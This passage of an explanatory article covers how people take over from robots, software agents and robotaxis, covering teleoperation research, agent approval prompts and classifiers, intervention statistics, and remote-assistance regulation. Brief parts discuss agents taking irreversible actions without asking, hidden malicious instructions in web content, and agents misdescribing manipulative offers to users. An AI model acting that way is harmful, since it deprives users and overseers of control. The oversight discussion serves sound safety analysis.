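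An owner may be happy to let an operator see the kitchen for ten minutes but not to let the company keep the video and train later robots on it. 1X has a strong interest in getting the second permission. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said when orders opened that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot. The two permissions should therefore be separate, so that an owner can use remote help without letting the company keep the video. Other people who live in the house or visit it also have a claim to be asked, since they didn't buy the robot.

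### When the operator's hand and the robot's hand don't match

Taking over a robot arm in the middle of a task creates a problem that mostly doesn't arise with a stationary car. Suppose a robot is gripping an electric drill when its operator takes over, and the operator's hand is half open in a sensor glove. Conventional teleoperation makes the robot's hand copy the operator's, so the robot opens its fingers and drops the drill.

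Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "gesture jump" in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. They studied it at Seed, ByteDance's research group, on a two-armed robot with two human-like hands, each with 21 degrees of freedom (independent movements). Operators wore motion-capture gloves with virtual-reality controllers strapped to the backs, and pressed a foot pedal to intervene.

The usual remedy is to copy the operator's movement since the takeover instead of the operator's pose. For a single joint, the rule is

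robot's new angle = robot's angle at takeover + (operator's angle now − operator's angle at takeover).

At the moment of takeover, the part in brackets is zero, so the robot doesn't move. Say the robot's finger is bent at 60 degrees and the operator's at 10. Direct copying would open the robot's finger by 50 degrees at once. Under the relative rule, it stays at 60, then moves to 65 if the operator bends her finger another 5 degrees.

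But now she can't let go of the drill. Straightening her own finger completely only takes 10 degrees off the robot's, which stays bent at 50. This is why relative control needs a clutch, which is a pedal or button that briefly disconnects the operator from the robot. She disconnects, bends her finger again while the robot holds still, then reconnects and straightens it, repeating this until the robot's finger is open. People do the same with a computer mouse when they lift it at the edge of the desk and put it back down in the middle.

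Another weakness of the relative rule is that it preserves the initial difference in shape between the operator's hand and the robot's. When the operator's thumb and forefinger touch, the robot's may still be a centimetre apart, which is a serious problem for picking up a screw.

### How Hand-in-the-Loop works

Li and colleagues keep the relative principle but apply it to the fingertips instead of the joints. At each step, the software searches for the set of joint angles that best satisfies four requirements:

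- Each robot fingertip should have moved, relative to the wrist, as far and in the same direction as the operator's has since the takeover.
- When the operator's thumb and a finger come close together, the robot's should close into a pinch.
- Parts of the hand should not collide with each other.
- The joints should not move far from where they were a moment ago.

The weights on the first two requirements change during the movement. The first has more weight when the operator's hand is open, but the second outweighs it as the thumb and finger approach each other. The robot's fingertips therefore meet even though the hands began in different positions.

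The researchers compared the new method with three alternatives, including direct copying and the simple relative rule. In each of ten trials, an operator established a grip, let the robot run by itself, and then intervened three times. On a bread-clip task, where the operator's hand and the robot's differed most, the simple rule cut the average jump by about 86% and the new method cut it by 99.8%. On the drill, the new method cut it by about 99%. Direct copying often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger, while the new method kept the grip almost every time.

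A smooth takeover is of little use if the operator then can't do the job, so a second experiment began with the operator already in control. Operators picked up small parts and put them in place. Two operators split the ten trials of each method.

| Method | Average time, small parts | Failed grasps, small parts | Drill trigger pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 52.9 seconds | 8 | 10 of 10 trials |
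| Simple relative rule | 56.7 seconds | 9 | 8 of 10 trials |
| Hand-in-the-Loop | 42.8 seconds | 1 | 8 of 10 trials |

The simple relative rule made the takeover much gentler but was slightly worse than direct copying for the work that followed. Hand-in-the-Loop avoided this trade-off on the small parts but not on the drill, where direct copying pressed the trigger every time. Li and colleagues explain that their finger mapping feels a little different from direct copying and operators without touch feedback needed some time to adapt. With only two operators and ten trials, a difference of two successes could easily be due to chance, but so could some of the differences in Hand-in-the-Loop's favour.

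### Sharing the arm with the policy

For the arms, the researchers blend the person's commands with the policy's. The policy keeps producing a target position for each arm. The software measures how fast the operator's wrist is moving, smooths the measurement, and adds a small displacement to that target:

arm's target = policy's target + (gain × operator's wrist velocity × length of one time step).

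The gain sets how strongly the operator's movement affects the arm's motion. If the policy is lowering a screwdriver slightly to the left of the screw, the operator can flick her wrist to the right while the policy continues downwards. When her wrist stops, the added term shrinks to zero, so she doesn't have to return her hand to a neutral position and no leftover offset pulls the arm aside.

In blended control, an operator who holds still gives the arm back to the policy, which continues with whatever it was doing. This could surprise the operator, because in most forms of teleoperation holding still also keeps the robot still. The method therefore has a "copilot" mode, in which the policy leads and the person adds small corrections, and a "full takeover" mode, in which the person's commands dominate. An operator who sees the robot about to crush something needs full takeover or a stop button,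 and has to choose it quickly.

The mode also affected how useful the recordings were for training. Li and colleagues first trained a policy on 20 hours of teleoperation across three long tasks, including unscrewing an assembly with the drill. They then continued training it on one more hour of either ordinary teleoperation or recordings of humans correcting the robot as it worked. On average, the policies trained on corrections scored 19% higher than those given more teleoperation, based on the number of stages completed in each task. Copilot recordings generally produced the best results, which the researchers attribute to the fact that the policy still controlled most of the movement.

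Each policy had only ten test runs, and the researchers were testing their own method. But if the result holds up, small corrections, the gentlest form of control, are also the most useful for training. Operators would then take over fully only when those aren't enough, much as Tesla describes its own last resort.

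## Handing over a software agent's task

A software agent uses the same pages, buttons and forms as a person, so its user can take over without special equipment such as a control glove or joystick. Stopping partway is also much less dangerous for a software agent than for a vehicle on the road. The user can usually finish a half-filled form an hour or two later, although the login may expire or someone else may book the last room.

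The serious risk comes from actions that nobody can undo. An agent can pay a bill, delete a folder or send an email in about a second. If it wrongly treats the action as correct, nothing prompts it to pause, and by the time its user looks, it is too late to take over.

### Who takes over

When a browser agent gets stuck, the helper is normally the user, who knows what they wanted and has the passwords and the bank card. Nobody else can decide whether a cheaper hotel further from the station is acceptable. But the user may be asleep at the time, and may not know how to fix a technical fault.

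If a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, the shop's own staff take over from it when needed. They know the returns policy and can make exceptions to it.

The provider's staff know the software best, but they would have to look into users' accounts and messages to help. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, the company's staff could see a user's content to investigate abuse, answer a support request, handle legal matters or improve its models. The page did not list joining a live task to rescue it. A provider could also have its staff quietly finish tasks and sell the result as automation, which would make disclosure more important.

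### A browser agent's handover

OpenAI launched its browser agent Operator in January 2025, later merged it into ChatGPT agent, and has now replaced both with ChatGPT Work. The new product has its own browser on a separate computer in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduces the successor to Magentic-UI, a research prototype from 2025. Microsoft says MagenticLite's users can take direct control at any point and approve critical actions such as logins.

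Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book a hotel room and then closes her laptop. The agent keeps working until the hotel's site requires a login, then pauses and shows her a sign-in form. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing. Her password goes straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI says the model working on the task can't see it. The login carries over to later tasks until it expires.

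The agent gets stuck on a calendar that doesn't respond to its clicks. It asks the user to take over, and she opens the remote browser on her phone. This is the same browser the agent was using, so the login and the search results are still there. She picks the dates herself and hands control back. The agent has to ask her again in the chat before it confirms the booking or pays.

Sometimes taking over doesn't help, because the website blocks the remote browser even when a person is controlling it. OpenAI then suggests that users open the page in their own browser, where they have to log in and search again. Two of the 12 people who tried Microsoft's prototype for *Magentic-UI* (2025) ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and were rejected even after they took over.

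The agent also has to find out what changed while the user was in control. Suppose she noticed that Friday was cheaper, moved the booking and paid for it. An agent that resumes its old plan might move the dates back or pay a second time. The agent should reread the page and check for a booking confirmation before doing anything else.

Resuming a task is harder if the agent couldn't see what the user did during the takeover. OpenAI captured no screenshots while a user controlled ChatGPT agent's browser, which protected passwords but also hid the user's changes from the agent until she handed back control. The agent tried to continue from its earlier state, and sometimes had to restart the run or ask her to take over again. For the current product, OpenAI promises that the model can't see what users type into the sign-in form, but doesn't say whether it can see the rest of a takeover. The product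 could ask the user for a one-line note at handback, such as "I moved it to Friday and paid", which would prevent most of the confusion.

Users can also lose track of a task's progress. OpenAI warned in an earlier version of its cloud browser page that on an iPhone a task might look paused after the user had approved an action, and that the final screenshot might be blank even though the task had finished. It told users to check the result before retrying, which could prevent a duplicate payment. Some of Magentic-UI's participants found it easy to return to a running task because the software summarised its progress, but one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a single view of the task in which the user can change the goal, inspect progress or take control, whether or not the agent has asked for help.

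### Handing a customer to an employee

In customer service, the person who takes over has usually not seen the task before. Suppose a customer writes to a furniture shop because her new table has a cracked leg. The shop's agent finds the order, asks for a photo and offers a replacement leg. She wants her money back, but the shop lets the agent refund no more than £100, so the agent transfers her to an employee. The agent might also transfer a customer who asks for a human, whose question it has failed to answer several times, or who raises a topic that the shop reserves for its staff, such as an injury.

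The shop has to decide how readily the agent should hand a customer over to an employee. If the agent keeps trying for too long, customers who need an employee can't reach one, but handing over at the first sign of annoyance leaves staff answering questions the agent could have handled.

The conversation then waits in a queue. The employee who picks it up needs the full transcript, the photo, confirmation of who the customer is and a list of what the agent has already done. A summary saves reading time but can't replace the transcript, because an agent that misunderstood the customer will repeat the misunderstanding in its summary.

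If the context goes missing, the customer has to start again. As an invented example, if that takes three minutes and the shop transfers 200 conversations a day, its staff spend ten hours a day hearing what customers have already typed. Losing the list of actions can be worse. If the agent has already ordered the replacement leg and the employee can't see the order, the shop refunds the table and sends the leg anyway. The employee may also refuse something the agent promised.

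Only the shops or their suppliers could provide evidence on how often transfers to employees happen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study of agents in real use, does not measure them. Customer service made up at most a few percent of the activity it covered on the company's public API.

### Approval beforehand and rescue afterwards

Human takeover works well when the mistake is still reversible. If an agent fills in the wrong delivery address, the user can correct it until the order goes through. Once an email has gone to the wrong person, the user can only apologise, so the agent has to ask before taking actions like this.

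*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval for every irreversible action but generally not for reversible ones, such as reading a file. It also suggests more scrutiny when an action is expensive, affects other people or is new to the agent, and suggests that the agent ask when it is unsure what the user meant.

Magentic-UI shows how software can apply such a rule. Its developers label each type of action in advance. The agent can scroll a page without asking because scrolling is never irreversible, but the user must approve every file upload because uploading always is. Clicking a button could be either, since the button might open a menu or place an order, so a separate language model judges each click. The hardest decisions are therefore left to a model that can be wrong. The participants also disagreed with some of the system's choices. Half thought it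 unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments.

The timing of the approval also matters, because a user who approves "book me a hotel" at the start doesn't yet know which hotel will ask for her passport number. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Instructions on a web page cannot count as the user's permission.

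Asking before every action can be less safe than asking about only a few, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of an agent's 200 actions would delete the wrong folder. If the user has to approve all 200 and reads only a quarter of the requests, the deletion gets through 75% of the time. If instead a classifier flags 90% of harmful actions and the user reads 90% of the few requests that remain, the user catches the deletion 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and it gets through only 19% of the time. Asking less often is safer here, but it would not be if this kind of mistake were missing from the training data and the classifier flagged only a quarter of such actions.

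Irreversible actions also seem to be rare enough for this to work. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, which would mean eight requests for every thousand actions. Its own model, Claude, classified the actions, and the company could not see what happened in its customers' systems afterwards.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier has replaced approval prompts by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed in August 2026 that this was better than constant prompts, but noted that auto mode would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.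 He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its abilities. Anthropic's new default is one such choice, and many users will probably never change it.

Approval also depends on the user seeing the situation correctly. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) warns that manipulative web pages pose risks that neither a person nor an agent can handle alone. If a page disguises a subscription as a free trial, the agent may call it a free trial when asking for approval, and the user will approve it. An operator looking through a robotaxi's cameras has the same problem when the image is poor.

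### How often agents ask and users interrupt

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's study of how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users interrupted it more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Experienced users also approved fewer individual actions. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step. They may also give it harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and that alone could make them interrupt more often.

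Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 14%, they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. So even where taking over is easy, people more often give advice than take over. That fits the robotaxi companies' preference for remote assistance, although a programmer can usually test the result of bad advice before it does harm.

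Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to request a password or other access (12%) and to get approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to ask at the right moment.

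Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The model, the product and the staff's skill may all have changed in those months, so the cause is unclear. Claude classified the sessions throughout the study, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

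The evidence on ordinary web tasks is smaller but more open. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a browser agent. Half the tasks were standard, such as finding a flight within a budget, and the participants chose the rest. People carried out about 16% of the steps according to the paper's averages but about 35% according to its totals, and the paper does not explain the difference.

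Participants stepped in when the agent made an error, repeated itself, or couldn't get past a menu or a CAPTCHA. They also stepped in because they hadn't fully described what they wanted. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not realise that the brand mattered to them until the agent picked the wrong one. An agent would find it hard to ask about a preference that its user hasn't noticed yet.

The researchers also measured what they call the handback rate, which is how often the agent took at least one more step after a person intervened. Some users made short corrections and returned control, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves. A third group alternated with the agent, and a fourth hardly intervened. A single rule for when the agent should ask for input would therefore annoy some people and leave others with too little control.

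### Whether help gets more tasks done

*ProSoftArena* (2026) compares two ways for an expert to help an agent. In one, the agent could ask the expert to carry out a step. In the other, the expert watched throughout, took over to correct serious errors and then handed back control. The comparison used only one program, the code editor VSCode, and two models from 2025.

| Model and type of task | No help | Agent can ask | Expert watches and takes over | Expert's working time per task |
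|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 seconds |
| GPT-5, multi-step | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 47.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 20.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, multi-step | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 62.4 seconds |

The percentages are task success rates, and the last column gives the expert's time when watching and taking over. Takeover helped a great deal, but the option to ask for help barely did, because the agents hardly used it. GPT-5 failed 44% of the basic tasks and never asked for help with them. On the multi-step tasks, it asked 0.3 times per task, while the watching expert stepped in 2.9 times. The percentages would fit a test of only 15 multi-step tasks per model, in which case the rise from 26.7% to 33.3% is one extra task.

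Some researchers try to make agents ask more reliably. *VeriOS* (2025) describes an agent that first judges whether a situation is normal. If it isn't, the agent must ask the user a question, then act on the answer without asking again. This prevents endless questions but forces the agent to act on an answer it may not have understood.

Guo and colleagues instead trained models to predict when a user would step in. Their best model was right on 85.3% of steps. A rule that always predicts no intervention would score the same, because people stepped in on only about one step in seven. Unlike that rule, the model caught some interventions. It scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed interventions and false alarms, and three commercial models scored between 0.15 and 0.29. Sixteen people who used an agent with such a predictor rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original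 participants had rated the agent without it. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier version, so the comparison was mostly between different people, and it measured their opinions rather than task completion.

*Magentic-UI* reports a larger benefit from help that the agent requests, but the helper was another language model playing the user. On 162 questions that required searching the web and reading files, the agent alone completed 30.3%. With a simulated user who had a written plan for each question, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But in 18% of tasks the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one, which could account for much of the gain. Unlike a person, a simulated user also replies immediately and never misses a notification.

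None of these experiments measures all the time the person spends. In *ProSoftArena*, experts working alone took an average of 14.8 seconds to complete a basic task across all 13 programs. The expert who took over from GPT-5 on basic tasks worked for 16 seconds, not counting the time spent watching. The VSCode tasks may have taken longer than average, but the expert could probably have done such short tasks alone. On multi-step tasks, the expert worked for 47.5 seconds, compared with an average of 83.1 seconds for people working alone. That would save time only if the expert could do something else until the agent needed help, and these agents rarely asked for help.

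## The case for disclosure and regulation of remote help

How much labour an agent saves depends on how often people have to help it, and robotaxi companies don't publish that number. Critics argue that without it, a transit agency that buys an autonomous service can't estimate the cost of running it at ten times the size. Nor can passengers judge how likely their car is to strand them if the phone network fails, or regulators tell how much of a good safety record comes from the software and how much from the people helping it, who may be tired, badly trained or too few.

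A fleet's crash record isn't enough to predict how its cars will cope when many of them need remote help at once. Suppose two fleets have the same crash record, but the cars in one need an answer from a person every 20 miles and the cars in the other every 20,000 miles. The fleets look identical on an ordinary day, but during a power cut that knocks out traffic lights across a city, the first fleet's cars will queue for operators and block junctions, while most of the second fleet's cars may keep going.

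### What each critic objects to

In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Senator Markey (2026) wrote that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard, but he objected that no federal standard governs them and that companies call their cars fully autonomous while withholding how often people help. He also opposes the use of overseas staff. According to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026), he told a Senate hearing that the practice was a safety issue and could create cybersecurity weaknesses, and added that Waymo was trying to replace the jobs of taxi drivers. The complaint about jobs would apply even if remote operators never made mistakes, so it needs to be assessed separately from the safety case.

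Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, told Wired that companies keep remote assistance secret because openness would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. She may be right about some companies, but a refusal to disclose is weak evidence that a company's systems often need help. A company whose systems very rarely need help might also hide that to keep rivals from learning how far ahead it is.

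Philip Koopman, a safety researcher long at Carnegie Mellon University, is more concerned with who is held responsible for a crash. He and the law professor William Widen have argued that the law should hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human one and make the manufacturer responsible when the computer driver breaches that duty. Under such a rule, an injured pedestrian would have to show only that the car drove carelessly and would not need to know how often it relies on remote help. Records of remote help would still matter because a manufacturer might blame the operator who gave the wrong answer, or the contractor that employs her.

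### Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent seven companies 14 questions, 11 about how their remote assistance works and the rest about crashes, training and internal policies. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told the Senate hearing that some of the company's operators were in the Philippines. Markey published his report on 31 March and announced that he was writing a bill to set standards for operators' location and qualifications, transmission delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

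The companies' letters and their later correspondence with Markey's staff gave these answers:

| Company | How often its vehicles get help | Where operators work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | "Varies" | Texas and Pennsylvania | US |
| May Mobility | Confidential | Michigan | US |
| Motional | No figure | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | No figure; cited security and confidentiality | United States | US |
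| Tesla | No figure; cited trade secrets | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | Confidential | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Local licence accepted in the Philippines |
| Zoox | No figure | United States | Required |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concludes that every company "refused" to disclose its help rate. None disclosed it, but "refused" is a little strong for Motional and Zoox, whose letters gave neither a figure nor a reason for omitting it.

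Motional has reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, and it may be, but the total number of interactions can't be determined from the share. Suppose that in 2022 there were 900 obstacle requests and 100 others. The share would fall to about 6% if obstacle requests dropped to six and the others stayed at 100, or if obstacle requests stayed at 900 and the others rose to 14,100.

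Waymo is the only one of the seven with operators overseas. About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time, and roughly half its operators work in the Philippines, where Waymo requires a Philippine driving licence, certified English and training on the road rules of the places the cars serve. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US exam, which is a reasonable worry when an operator has to interpret a school bus or an unfamiliar sign. But a licence is only a rough measure of how well someone reads a camera image. Motional's exceptions are for people who could not get a licence because of a physical disability, which need not affect their judgement of a street scene. The operator who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan. A test on local road rules using real recorded scenes would measure the skill more directly, and a regulator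 could require it of operators in any country.

The better argument for keeping operators in the United States is accountability. After a crash, American investigators can seize a company's records in Michigan or order a worker there to testify. In the Philippines, they would need the government's cooperation. Waymo oversees its operators there through vendors, so investigators would also have to go through another company to reach a witness. Markey's office also mentions foreign data-protection law and longer transmission delays.

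The investigation relies on the companies' own accounts, and Markey had taken a position before he asked for them. Five days earlier, he had introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which his office said would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. The findings about Waymo's staff are still reliable because Waymo supplied the facts itself and had nothing to gain from inventing them.

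### The companies' reasons for withholding the number

One reply is that remote assistance was never secret. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, points out that Waymo described its system publicly in May 2024. Zoox published a safety report and videos on its operators, and Interiano wrote that Aurora had discussed remote assistance in public since 2019 and had briefed Markey's office on it in October 2025. This only partly rebuts the claim by Markey's office that the public was largely unaware of the practice, because few passengers read company blogs, and Miller himself faults the industry for preferring not to draw attention to it. It also doesn't address the main complaint, since none of these publications gave Markey the number he wanted.

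May Mobility and Waymo argue that the number of requests for remote help would be misleading. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way of counting. Waymo wrote that the raw number is "not material" to how well its system performs, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

Raw request counts can mislead. In a hypothetical example, company A's cars send 100 requests per 1,000 miles. The cars resolve 95 of these themselves, and for the other five an operator only checks whether the cabin is clean. Company B's cars send ten requests over the same distance, and each time an operator has to draw a path around something. By raw count, A appears ten times as dependent on people as B, although its cars never needed help with driving.

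But Markey's question covered both the raw number of requests and the proportion of sessions that led to human input altering the vehicle's driving plan. For that proportion, company A would have answered 0% and company B 100%, and nobody would have been misled. If the companies count differently, a regulator could make their answers comparable by defining a session and an altered plan.

A harder problem is that a company could improve its published help rate by making its cars request help less often. In Austin, a car that passed the school bus without requesting help would have broken the same law but improved the help rate. A regulator would therefore have to consider the help rate alongside the numbers of stranded vehicles and traffic violations, which should rise if cars stop requesting help when they need it.

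The remaining argument against disclosure is trade secrecy. Waymo wrote that the figures would give rivals insight into its engineering progress and growth plans, and that releasing some of its internal information could threaten national security. A competitor could probably learn something from a monthly help rate for each city, but much less from one national figure published a year late. Waymo has also selectively released favorable information. It told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen "materially", a claim outsiders can't check.

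Secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding help rates from a regulator than from the public. NHTSA could receive the rates in confidence, as it did Tesla's crash descriptions. Aurora offered Markey a private briefing, and Waymo objected to giving the data in a letter without legal protection. A confidential filing would address most of Waymo's objection. But it would do little for passengers or for a city choosing between two services, because they would have to trust that the regulator had reviewed the rates.

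### Cruise and Nate

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, disclosed its help rate under pressure. In November 2023, weeks after California suspended its driverless permits over a crash in which a car dragged a pedestrian, The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, replied online that operators assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise also told CNBC that the cars had a remote help session about every four to five miles, and that they often started one before it was certain they needed help.

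The two descriptions can both be true. A car averaging 10 mph in city traffic takes 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 3% of that time is about 49 seconds, so one session of under a minute every half hour could produce both figures. But a car that gets help "three percent of the time" sounds much more independent than one that gets help "every four or five miles." A disclosure rule would have to specify the unit, because companies will otherwise choose the one that sounds better.

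General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, so nobody can say whether publishing the figures would have harmed Cruise in the long run. The figures are also too old to be used as an estimate of any company's current rate.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any online shop with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission brought a parallel civil case. Prosecutors alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were actually completing them by hand, with an automation rate of effectively zero.

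Customers received their orders whether software or contractors placed them. But prosecutors say investors thought they were funding software that could handle a million more orders at little extra cost, when they were funding a call centre that would have to hire more people to do so. Saniger is charged over what he told investors, so a company that openly used contractors would not have committed this offence. The robotaxi companies' case is different because they admit that they use remote operators but don't say how often. Fraud law punishes companies for claiming a false automation rate but doesn't generally require private companies to publish the true one, so critics want a separate disclosure rule.

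### Operators' working conditions

Nearly everything public about the job comes from the employers' letters to Markey, which do not quote operators or state wages. Aurora's specialists are employees who can receive bonuses and shares. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours a shift in the seat, with a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks, and work at most five days in a row. May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. The example shifts in Waymo's letter last nine hours, and one runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m.

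Aurora's shifts are the longest, but a night with a few requests from trucks may tire a person less than six hours of constant requests. The letters don't include the number of requests an operator handles per hour, which would be the most useful figure for judging fatigue.

The companies also treat fatigue differently. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports it, and May Mobility says that removing a tired operator from duty is not a disciplinary measure. Tesla excuses operators who report symptoms, but also says that drowsy or fatigued driving can lead to dismissal. A Tesla operator who notices at the end of a long session that she has been struggling for an hour may therefore choose not to report it.

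Waymo grades its operators on correctness and on how quickly they handle requests. These goals conflict, and outsiders don't know which takes priority when an image is unclear. Waymo also randomly tests 45% of its operators for drugs and alcohol every three months. If it draws the names independently each time, about 9% will go a full year without a random test (0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09).

### Rules in California

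The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced a full revision of the state's rules on 28 April 2026. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the new rules set licensing qualifications and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Nuro told Markey that the state was already reviewing its California-based assistants and adding them to its permits. A licensing rule alone doesn't restrict where operators work, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold licences too.

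Companies must now report more about system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. The data should include a car that sits in a junction for 20 minutes because nobody could help it, but probably won't include one that an operator frees in ten seconds. The reports will therefore show where remote help failed more clearly than how much the cars rely on it.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation they see. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The notice could prompt a regulator to ask what the operator told the car, while the recording still exists.

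### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, in force since 1 December 2025. According to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, it is a five-year trial with national rules on permits, technical requirements and responsibility. The vehicle needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and may run only in an approved area. The remote driver must meet the ordinance's requirements, and both the driver and the control equipment must be physically in Germany.

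heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* describes the technology as important for supporting autonomous driving. A remote driver could, for example, take over from an autonomous vehicle that has reached the edge of the area where it can drive itself. The ordinance doesn't cover an operator who only advises. For driverless vehicles, that role belongs to the technical supervisor created by the 2021 law.

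The United Kingdom has gone furthest in licensing companies instead of individuals. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that runs journeys with nobody in the vehicle responsible for driving will need an operator's licence. Ministers say they aim to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, and regulations will set much of the detail. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, and it restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. These provisions address the critics' complaint more directly than a rule about where operators are located.

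In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended requiring companies to get permission to drive vehicles remotely when the vehicle is beyond the driver's line of sight and has no safety driver aboard. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, because the police could not easily enforce British law against a driver in another country.

### Federal bills in the United States

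Existing federal rules require companies to report certain crashes but not how often people help their vehicles remotely. Zoox is a partial exception because the exemption that lets it run its unconventional vehicles expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting conditions.

The most detailed federal proposal, in the BUILD America 250 Act, covers trucks and buses. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises its terms, but despite that title, the full House had not yet voted. Remote drivers would need the qualifications and licence to operate a commercial vehicle, and time spent monitoring a self-driving truck would count as driving time. The bill would also permanently require the existing crash reports. Hoodline's *Capitol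 Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes its requirement that remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers of driverless trucks be "physically located within the United States".

The bill's effect on Aurora would depend largely on whether its remote specialists count as drivers. They are already in the United States, but Aurora requires them to hold only a basic driving licence. Truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest, so a 12-hour monitoring shift would approach or exceed that limit. Aurora would presumably reply that its specialists answer requests and neither drive nor monitor. But the bill refers to remote assistants who perform "covered aspects" of the driving task, and SAE International would class such work as remote driving.

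No comparable bill for robotaxis has such broad support. The SELF DRIVE Act, which covers passenger cars, cleared a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Donnelly's *Remote assistance operators* describes a proposal, prompted by Markey's report, to require operators to work in the United States and hold a local driving licence.

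Cities may act first. In November 2026 a District of Columbia council member published a revised bill that would let the local regulator limit remote operators' hours, set staffing ratios and require them to hold a driving licence. The bill would also give collective bargaining rights to ride-hailing drivers and to contractors who repair the vehicles, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). Rogers does not list remote operators among those who would gain these rights.

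## Noticing trouble and acting in time

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats a slow connection between a robotaxi and its remote operator as a safety defect, because a vehicle suddenly in danger would need guidance immediately. The robotaxi companies reply that their vehicles avoid collisions unaided and that operators only sort out situations in which the vehicle can safely wait, so a slow connection is mostly a nuisance.

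Whether a remote operator can prevent harm depends on how early the problem is detected and how long the operator then needs to act.

### Who raises the alarm

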